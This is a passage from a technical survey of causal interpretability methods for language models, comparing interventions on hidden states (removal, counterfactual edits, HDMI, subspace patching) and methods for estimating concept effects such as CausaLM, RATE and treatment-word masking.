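Canby and colleagues have suggested that removing number from a representation produces a state the model never needs. Every noun in a sentence has a number, so BERT never had to represent a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and its later layers may treat the result unpredictably. A counterfactual intervention aims for a state that ordinary sentences do produce. The explanation is plausible, but "The sheep ___" is a partial counterexample because it leaves the number open. An investigator could compare BERT's behavior on such sentences with its behavior after removal.

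The scoring may also penalize errors in removal more than errors in counterfactual edits. A counterfactual edit gets full marks if it pushes the hidden state well past the probe's boundary, whereas a removal has to land exactly on it. Suppose the validation probe's log-odds for "singular" are ten times a state's position along some direction. If a removal leaves the state at 0.2 instead of 0, the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 88%, and the removal scores only 0.24. A counterfactual edit with the same error, landing at −1.8 instead of −2, scores almost 1.

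Some of the weakness may also come from the removal methods. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that nullspace projection makes random changes to the hidden states, and they recommend mean projection or LEACE instead. Canby and colleagues tested neither, so their results don't rule out a better form of removal. They think nullspace projection and R-LACE tend to remove information incompletely because the methods' designers tried to minimize collateral damage.

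### Checking the validation probes

The scores depend on the accuracy of the validation probes, which were trained on ordinary hidden states and may misclassify edited ones. This is a particular concern for the gradient methods, because an adversarial attack on one classifier often works on another trained separately for the same task. A validation probe could therefore classify an edited state as plural because it shares a weakness with the probe that guided the edit, even if BERT would still treat the subject as singular.

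Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear validation probes, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed, though AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. The models' own predictions are better evidence. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of cases, and counterfactual methods could reduce this to nearly zero. Edits that only scrambled the representation should have left BERT right about half the time, so these edits must have reversed its choice.

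Removal affected the predictions less than counterfactual edits did, and Canby and colleagues take the general pattern that more complete edits change behaviour more as support for their framework. But comparing the two kinds of edit this way is unfair, because a perfect removal would leave BERT guessing, which should cut its accuracy by roughly half, while a perfect counterfactual edit should make it wrong nearly every time. The edit with the largest effect on predictions also isn't necessarily the best. On Pythia-160M, the gradient methods changed the most predictions at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were nearly complete but much less selective.

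Selectivity has no comparable check, since BERT's choice of verb doesn't show whether the edit preserved the number of "keys". The test also covers only one other property, so an edit could ruin the tense of the verb or the meaning of the sentence and still have a selectivity of 1.

Investigators can avoid validation probes by testing the other properties through the model's answers as well. Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, *RAVEL*, from facts about entities such as cities. If an investigator believes she has found the part of a hidden state that encodes which country Paris is in, she can replace it with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model's answers should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. No separate classifier has to interpret the edited state. On Llama 2 7B, the best method was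 a version of distributed alignment search trained to change one attribute and leave the others alone. The approach requires properties that can be tested by asking the model a question, which is easy for a city's language but harder for whether BERT represents a gap as being inside a relative clause.

Canby and colleagues' results for the final layer have a limitation that better probes wouldn't remove. The hidden state at the gap feeds directly into the prediction in that layer, so it already has to distinguish "locks" from "lock". A probe for the subject's number can succeed by detecting the number of the verb that BERT is about to predict, and editing what it detects will change the verb regardless of how BERT computed it. The researchers don't claim that the experiment shows how BERT handles agreement, and they say that earlier layers might have given different results. They measured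 the reliability of the edits in those layers, and the gradient methods did best nearly everywhere. On Pythia-160M, linear methods did worse in the middle layers than in the first and last, which suggests that evidence of linear representations at either end of a model may not carry over to its middle.

### Editing without a probe

If the probe that guides an edit can pick the wrong direction, one solution is to do without it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, propose hidden-state driven margin intervention, or HDMI, which takes its direction from the language model's own output. The investigator names the word the model prefers, such as "is", and the word it should prefer after the edit, such as "are". If $\phi$ gives the model's score for each word before it converts the scores to probabilities, HDMI repeatedly moves the hidden state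 in the direction that most increases the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi_{\text{are}} - \phi_{\text{is}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha \nabla_h \mathcal{L}$$

Lowering the score for "is" matters because "is" and "are" have similar vectors, so a change meant only to raise "are" can also raise "is". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out the second term reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74.

Khorasani and colleagues scored the edits in the final layer with validation probes, as Canby and colleagues had done, on sentences from the same Wikipedia collection. The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order.

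| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

HDMI scores well, but its lead over the gradient methods may be partly due to tuning. Canby and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.9 for those methods on every Pythia model they tested, the smallest of which is only about twice the size of Pythia-70M. They tried 29 limits on the size of the edit, from 0.005 to 5. Khorasani and colleagues list three (0.5, 1 and 10), so they may have missed the best range. Their paper also gives two sets of scores for projected gradient descent on Pythia-70M. The second set (0.54, 0.41 and 0.47) is identical to the Llama results, which suggests a copying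 error.

HDMI was also tested on CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced in 2024. The benchmark consists of pairs of short texts that differ in one grammatical feature and call for different next words, such as "John walked because" (he) and "Jane walked because" (she). HDMI's completeness was at or near 1 on almost all of the tasks. It did badly on one set of sentences with a displaced element, as in questions that begin with "what". Its selectivity on that set was 0.47 on Llama, and its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for the fast gradient sign method.

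Many of the selectivity scores on CausalGym are exactly 1 for every method, and these probably mean little. The edit was supposed to preserve the type of the most recent preposition, but neither "John walked because" nor its partner has a preposition. If all the texts in a task are alike in this way, the validation probe learns only one answer and will output it whatever the edit does.

### An edit chosen to change the output

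HDMI changes the output by design, so the change can't be evidence that the model uses the property. In the final layer, the gradient is the difference between two rows of the model's output weights, $d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, which is the same for every sentence. Khorasani and colleagues used thirty steps of size 1, which add $30d$ to the hidden state and raise the margin of "are" over "is" by exactly $30\lVert d\rVert^2$. The same procedure would make the model prefer "rotate" to "is", but that wouldn't show that the model had been tracking a property called "rotate".

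Khorasani and colleagues judge HDMI by its validation scores rather than by whether the output changes, but those scores also can't show whether the model uses the property. Take the hidden state $(2, 1)$ from the earlier example, where a probe reads the subject's number along $(1, 0)$, and suppose the output depends only on the second property, along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving the state 4 units against the second direction gives $(-0.4, -2.2)$. The second score goes from 2 to −2, so the verb changes. The first score goes from 2 to −0.4, so the validation probe now predicts "plural". The investigator sees both the verb and the subject's predicted number change, even though the verb never depended on what the probe detects. A selectivity test would reveal the problem only if it included the second property.

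Effects that the edit was not designed to produce would be more informative. An investigator could find the direction with "is" and "are", apply it in an early layer, and see whether the model also changes "has" to "have" and, later in the sentence, "itself" to "themselves". If it did, the edit would have changed something the model uses for several grammatical decisions. Distributed alignment search comes closer to this standard than HDMI because it looks for one part of the hidden state that works across many pairs of sentences.

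Khorasani and colleagues describe a case that looks like such an effect. They built a version of HDMI that edits longer passages by taking account of words still to come, and used it to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who "took his own bag and left the room". The subject remained "the boy", but the model's next sentence began "She was very upset". They take this as a sign that the hidden state now encodes the other gender. The simpler explanation is that the text already contained "her own bag", so the model would probably have continued with "she" without any edit to its hidden states. A fair test would compare the continuation with what the unedited model writes after the same words.

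### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching* that even copying part of a state from a real sentence can mislead. In a small network like the one they use as an illustration, an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number carries information about the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero, so only the third passes information about the input to the output.

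Let the base input be 1 and the source input −1, so the hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0, -1)$. The table shows the result of copying different parts of the source state into the base state.

| Part copied | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

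Copying the third number changes the output to −1, as it should. Copying the part along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ has exactly the same effect without changing the third number. The first number supplies the information about the source, and the second passes it to the output. A search for directions that change the output correctly can't distinguish the real pathway from this one, and testing on new inputs wouldn't help, since both produce the same output for every $x$.

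Makelov and colleagues report the same thing in language models. Their tasks included recalling facts and completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To detect the illusion, they split a direction they had found into the part that affects the output of the next set of weights and the part that doesn't. If the direction represents what the model uses, removing the part that doesn't affect the output should make no difference, but in the illusory cases the intervention's effect mostly disappeared. They still think the approach can work when other evidence already indicates where in the model to look.

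Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, answered in 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations that anyone would want to accept, so the test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as sound. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions.

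The reply casts doubt on the test and on how common the problem is, but the small network still shows that the right output doesn't prove an edit used the right pathway. RAVEL's requirement that other attributes stay the same doesn't prove it either, since an edit through a dormant pathway could leave them unchanged. In the small network, the edit can be detected because the second number of the edited state is −1, while every real input produces a state where that number is 0.

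### States that no text produces

This suggests checking whether edited states resemble those the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often move hidden states outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, in directions that don't affect the model's behaviour, from those that activate hidden pathways, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. To reduce the second kind, they train the intervention with an added term that keeps edited states closer to natural ones, and they report that this works without making the interventions less useful for interpretation.

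Khorasani and colleagues ran into a similar problem at the model's input in 2026. A language model normally receives the vector for one word at each step. To let information about later edits flow backwards, they tried feeding it an average of many words' vectors, weighted by the words' probabilities. They report that the text soon lost its fluency, even when they made no edit to the hidden states. They therefore used the averages only to calculate which way to move the hidden state, and generated the text from vectors very close to those of single words.

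A result can be worth keeping even if the intervention put the model in a state outside its normal range. The Othello edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game, and a pathway the model doesn't normally use would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The methods that copy part of a state usually assume that a property occupies a linear part of it, so that a rotation is enough to separate it from the rest. Nonlinear edits did better almost everywhere in Canby and colleagues' results, but dropping the linear assumption can cause problems. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation with a nonlinear map, copy part of the mapped state and map the result back. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can align any network with any algorithm.

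An absurd algorithm for subject-verb agreement makes the result less surprising. Let $A$ be "yes" if the subject begins with a letter from A to M, and let $B$ be "yes" if either $A$ is "yes" or the subject is plural, but not both. The algorithm chooses a plural verb if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is "yes". For "boy", both are "yes", so the verb is singular. For "teachers", only $B$ is "yes", so the verb is plural. The algorithm always chooses the right form, but it is hard to believe that BERT computes anything like $A$ to choose a verb form.

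An intervention could seem to show that it does. Copying $A$ from "teachers" into the sentence about the boy changes $A$ to "no" and leaves $B$ at "yes", so the algorithm now selects a plural verb. If each sentence has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the sentence, look up its values of $A$ and $B$, and store them separately. After the copying, it converts the new combination into some hidden state that makes BERT predict "lock". The experiment succeeds for every pair of sentences, but only because the map itself implements the algorithm. Checking for unusual states might not reveal this, because the new state can in principle be extremely close to one that a real sentence produces.

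Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice, using language models with random weights that couldn't complete a sentence with the right name. They found maps under which, in 100% of cases, interventions gave the result the algorithm predicted. Hewitt and Liang had similarly found that more flexible probes could memorise random labels. Requiring maps to be linear prevents the worst of this, but it would also miss properties that a model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow without first assuming something about how models encode information.

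One response is to test whether the map generalises. A map that has only memorised a list of sentences should fail on subjects and sentence structures that were absent from its training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise argue that what a network computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. RAVEL applies this by testing each method on entities and prompts that were not used to train it. How different the new cases need to be is a matter of judgement, because a flexible map might also learn a rule that extends to many new sentences, such as how to recognise a subject's first letter.

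The other response is to run the same search where it ought to fail, such as on a model with random weights or with an algorithm that nobody believes the model uses. Arora and colleagues included such a control in CausalGym. For each grammatical task, they also tried to make the model produce arbitrary words unrelated to the grammar, which measures how far a method can force an output by itself. If a method does much better on the real task than on the control, that is some evidence about the model, although another sensible hypothesis might have done equally well.

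## Measuring the effect of one concept when others vary with it

Researchers may want to know how much a concept affects a model's output, as well as whether the model uses it. For example, they might want to measure how much praise for the service raises the predicted rating of a restaurant review. Reviews that praise the service also tend to praise the food, so the difference in average predicted rating between reviews that praise the service and reviews that don't reflects the effects of both kinds of praise.

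Suppose a classifier starts every review at a 30% chance of being positive, then adds 10 points if the review praises the service and 40 points if it praises the food. Suppose 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 20% of the others. The average prediction is then 72% for reviews that praise the service and 38% for the rest, a difference of 34 points, although praising the service adds only 10.

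Researchers define the average effect of a concept on a model's output $f$ as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X(1)) - f(X(0))\big]$$

where $X(1)$ is the text with the concept, and $X(0)$ is the same text without it. In the example, back-door adjustment for the food would recover the 10 points. Real reviews also differ in length, tone and many things that nobody has labelled, so investigators usually try to approximate the missing version of each text instead.

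### Training a copy of the model to forget

In 2020, rewriting a text to change only one concept was too hard for the available language models. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, therefore changed the representation and left the text alone. They take a copy of BERT and train it further with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

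The first term is BERT's ordinary training loss. The second is the loss for predicting a confounder that the copy should still represent, such as the opinion of the food. The third is the loss for predicting the concept it should no longer represent, such as the opinion of the service. Training adjusts a small classifier to predict that concept, while the minus sign means that BERT's weights are adjusted to make the classifier less accurate.

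The researchers then train one classifier on the ordinary BERT and another on the altered copy, run both on the same texts and average the differences between their predictions. When there are several labels, the difference for each text is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) counts as 0.6.

To check these estimates, they made texts for which they could measure the effect directly. They deleted the adjectives from product and film reviews, and they changed the names and pronouns in template sentences about people's moods to alter the person's gender or race. They also made versions of the data in which the concept was strongly correlated with the label. The table compares the directly measured effect with three estimates. "Group difference" compares texts with and without the concept, and nullspace projection deletes the concept's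 linear directions without protecting anything else.

| Concept and data | Measured effect | CausaLM | Group difference | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives, skewed | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, skewed | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
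| Race, skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the measured effects. Nullspace projection greatly overestimates these effects, probably because it also removes information about other concepts, as Feder and colleagues suggest.

The group difference may look worse here than it should, because the two measures average differently. The measured effect averages the size of the change in each text, so a rise in one text and an equal fall in another both add to it. The group difference averages the predictions first, so such changes can cancel. Deleting adjectives could make positive reviews look less positive and negative ones less negative, while hardly changing the average predictions. This would explain why the group difference is far too small even in the balanced data, where confounding should be weak.

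The close match for gender and race is also somewhat puzzling. The measured effect comes from switching a person's gender, whereas CausaLM compares a classifier that detects gender with one that mostly can't. If the second classifier's predictions fell midway between those for a man and a woman, CausaLM's estimate should be about half the measured effect. Because the second classifier is trained separately, it can also learn to rely more on other features. A classifier that can't detect opinions of the service might give more weight to the food, in which case its predictions wouldn't show how the original classifier would respond to a different review.

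Classifiers trained on skewed data and tested on balanced data were more accurate with the altered copy than with ordinary BERT for all four concepts. Accuracy rose most for the topic of a review, from 58.4% to 74.2%.

### Human edits, proxies and matched reviews

Template sentences and reviews without adjectives are poor substitutes for ordinary writing, so for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people edit restaurant reviews to change the opinion of a single aspect, such as the ambiance. An investigator can run any classifier on the original and edited reviews and take the difference in its outputs as the effect of that aspect. The investigator can then test how closely an explanation method estimates this effect without using the edits.

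*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes training a second model to imitate a classifier on real texts and approximate counterfactuals. The second model can predict how the classifier would respond if a concept changed. Two versions of this method did about equally well on CEBaB.

Gat and colleagues (2023) use a large language model to write the missing version of each text, or find a real text that can stand in for it. For a review that praises both the food and the service, a good match would praise the food just as much but complain about the service. A real customer wrote the matched review, but if people who complain about the service also write longer reviews, and the matching doesn't account for length, the comparison will include the effect of length. A generated review can stay closer to the original, but the language model may change details it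 was instructed to keep.

### Rewriting the text twice

Unwanted changes by the rewriter can make an irrelevant attribute appear to have an effect. In an experiment with reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tested whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The table gives the scores for one review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe".

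| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the typos, and comparing it with the first rewrite gives an effect of zero.

RATE uses this second comparison throughout. Let $R$ be the score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ the result of rewriting answer $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$. The estimated effect for one answer is

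$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and the average of $\delta$ over all the answers estimates $\tau$. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute.

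The assumption about direction is doubtful for some attributes. For example, GPT-4o might add 50 words when it makes an answer more helpful and remove 50 when it makes one less helpful. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as helpfulness, and rewriting twice wouldn't cancel the difference in length.

Each round of rewriting may also polish the text a little more, which would bias the estimate. If the second round always adds 0.1 to the score, the estimated effect will be 0.1 too high for answers that started with the attribute and 0.1 too low for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but they remain in the estimate for each group alone.

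When the researchers put typos in a larger share of the words, the simple group difference and the single rewrite both made the vowel look increasingly harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, expecting it to be close to zero. As they selected reviews to make length and positive sentiment more strongly correlated, the group difference changed a lot. The single rewrite's estimate became more negative but stayed small, and RATE's estimate didn't change.

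For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the group difference did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from biased measurements. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the new model improved less on length than the group difference suggests, and it may have started penalising complexity.

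These results don't rule out a preference for longer answers. If GPT-4o lengthens an answer without adding useful content, RATE measures the effect of padding rather than of extra detail. An investigator's instructions to the rewriter determine which effect she measures, so she has to read some rewrites to know what "length" meant in her experiment. The method is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

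### Changing the grammar of real sentences

Grammatical edits leave less room for interpretation, because the rules of a language determine which words have to change. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses such edits to measure how gender and number affect a model's hidden states. For example, its program makes the programmer female in the Spanish sentence "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") by changing it to "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The program uses a diagram of the sentence's grammar to find the words that must agree with the noun, so it changes the first "el" but not the second.

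With $h$ for the hidden state at the noun and $S$ for the set of sentences, the estimated effect of gender is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big[h(s_{\text{masculine}}) - h(s_{\text{feminine}})\big]$$

One version of each sentence comes from the collection and the other from the program. The result is a vector rather than a number, because it describes a change in the hidden state.

A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled edits correct, so the estimate is quite noisy. The program also keeps the rest of the sentence even if it no longer makes sense. For example, it turned a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies into one about a man doing so. Such sentences help separate grammatical gender from the topics that usually accompany it, but the model will seldom have seen them in training.

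For multilingual BERT, the paired estimates from two collections of Spanish text pointed in nearly the same direction. The simple difference between masculine and feminine sentences was less consistent across the two, probably because the collections cover different subjects. Estimates from template sentences, which have similar structures, differed substantially from estimates based on real text.

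Amini and colleagues then tested whether the average effect holds in individual sentences. They hid an article such as "el" and measured how much RoBERTa's predictions for it differed between the original sentence and the edited one. Adding the paired estimate to the original hidden state, or subtracting it, removed 86% of this gap for gender and 70% for number, compared with 78% and 72% for the simple difference. The results for both estimates varied a lot between sentences.

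Probes trained to predict a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence scored above 90% on ordinary test sentences, but only about 60% when the test set included the edited sentences. Training on both kinds of sentence raised accuracy, but it remained well below the original level. Much of the original accuracy must therefore have come from the context, such as the mention of a birth.

The same edits can measure how a noun's gender affects the model's output. RoBERTa made "hermoso" or "hermosa" ("beautiful") more probable when the noun was feminine, and "racional" ("rational") more probable when it was masculine. Both versions of each sentence had the same context, so this difference can't come from masculine and feminine nouns appearing in sentences about different subjects.

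### Finding the layers responsible for toxic output

The same confounding can affect a search for the parts of a network that produce toxic text. Conversations about politics, for instance, may be toxic more often than others. A part that responds to politics will then be more active when the output is toxic, even if it has nothing to do with insults.

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) adjusted for the topic of the prompt. For each layer, they estimated how much toxicity would change if the prompt stayed the same but one block of that layer responded as it would to a different prompt. They reweighted the examples to make prompt and topic roughly unrelated, and used similar weights to account for the block's activity. The method needs only one run of the model on each prompt, with no edits to its hidden states.

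They applied this to two fairly small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. After adjustment, responsibility for toxicity was spread more evenly across the layers, especially in Bloomz. If that is right, disabling a few parts of the network would do less to prevent toxic output than an unadjusted search suggests.

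The evidence is limited. A computer sorted the prompts into only three topics, and Bloomz's toxicity rates for these were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%. Because these rates are similar, topic probably could have confounded the original estimates only slightly, so part of the change may come from how the method estimates its weights. Fotouhi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and they hadn't yet tested whether disabling the blocks reduces toxicity. They also measured whole blocks with thousands of dimensions, so the study doesn't show how toxicity is distributed over individual neurons.

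Comparable cases are also hard to find with their method, because a prompt completely determines the network's activity and an exact pattern of activity normally occurs with only one prompt. They eased this problem by compressing the activity and the prompts to 25 numbers each.

### When the text reveals the treatment

Adjustment requires texts with and without the concept that are otherwise similar, a requirement called overlap. Amini and colleagues met this requirement by leaving out nouns such as "puente" ("bridge"), which is always masculine. Overlap is harder to ensure when an investigator adjusts for a vector computed from the whole text, because the vector may encode the concept under study.

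*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) analyses this problem for the effects of texts on readers, such as whether a positive review leads people to buy a product. Suppose books and films differ both in how often people buy them and in how often reviewers like them. To adjust for the type of product, an investigator computes a vector for each review and compares reviews with similar vectors. But the vectors also encode words like "loved" and "hated", so reviews with similar vectors tend to be all positive or all negative, and she can't compare positive reviews with negative ones. A better language model makes this worse, because its vectors distinguish positive from negative reviews more clearly.

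The researchers show how quickly overlap disappears. Let $e$ be the probability that a review is positive given its vector, and let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting this from the vector. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5,

$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

This holds because even the best classifier is wrong at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time on reviews in that range. If a classifier can predict sentiment from the vectors with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the reviews can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The other reviews have few or no comparable reviews with the opposite sentiment.

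Removing all information about sentiment from the vectors is a poor solution. An edit such as LEACE can also remove the product type, because the product type helps predict whether a review is positive. Neubrander and colleagues instead hide the words that define the treatment before they train the model that computes the vectors. "I loved this book" and "I hated this film" become "I ___ this book" and "I ___ this film", which leaves the product visible.

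The first test used simulated documents represented by their mix of topics. The true effect was 0.5, and the simple difference between groups was off by 0.110 on average. LEACE had the same bias because it removed the information needed for adjustment. Masking reduced the bias to about 0.009. It also reduced the share of documents with a treatment probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 from nearly all to 1.7%.

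For real language, they used Amazon reviews of health products, simulated the outcomes, and computed the vectors with DistilBERT. They trained DistilBERT on masked reviews, with a penalty for treatment probabilities near 0 or 1, but gave it the full reviews when estimating the effect. The number of blanks can reveal the treatment if, for example, positive reviews tend to contain more of the listed words. The table shows results for a continuous outcome with weaker and stronger confounding. Error is the average squared error, and the last column is the share of test reviews with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9 in a typical run.

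| Method | Error, weaker | Error, stronger | Share with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group difference | 0.367 | 1.124 | – |
| TextCause | 0.275 | 0.613 | – |
| TI-estimator, best version | 0.025 | 0.042 | 3–6% |
| Masking | 0.020 | 0.044 | 87–88% |

TextCause and the TI-estimator are earlier methods that also adjust for vectors from DistilBERT but leave the treatment words visible. Masking these words restores overlap. Its estimates are less biased than those of the best TI-estimator but vary more between runs, so the total error is similar. For a yes-or-no outcome, masking had the lowest error of all the methods at both levels of confounding. The simulation somewhat favours masking because the researchers took the confounders from the masked text, so masking could never hide the information needed for adjustment.

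They also applied the method to 8,000 complaints to a US consumer agency, to see whether hedged language affects how promptly companies respond. Timely responses were 3.3 percentage points less common for hedged complaints than for confident ones. After masking and adjustment, the estimated effect was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 2.3, so hedging may have no effect.

Masking requires a list of words that define the treatment, but some of these words also convey other information. "Delicious" expresses praise and also shows that the review is about food, so masking it removes information about the topic that the investigator may need for adjustment. Concepts such as politeness can be difficult to capture in a list.

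To measure how one concept affects a model's output, a researcher can run the model on texts edited to change that concept and keep the others the same, since real texts may not include such cases. If she instead matches real texts by their vectors, the ones most similar to a restaurant review that praises the service will usually praise the service too. She could hide the words about service before computing the vectors, as long as enough text remains to match the reviews on food, noise and ambiance.
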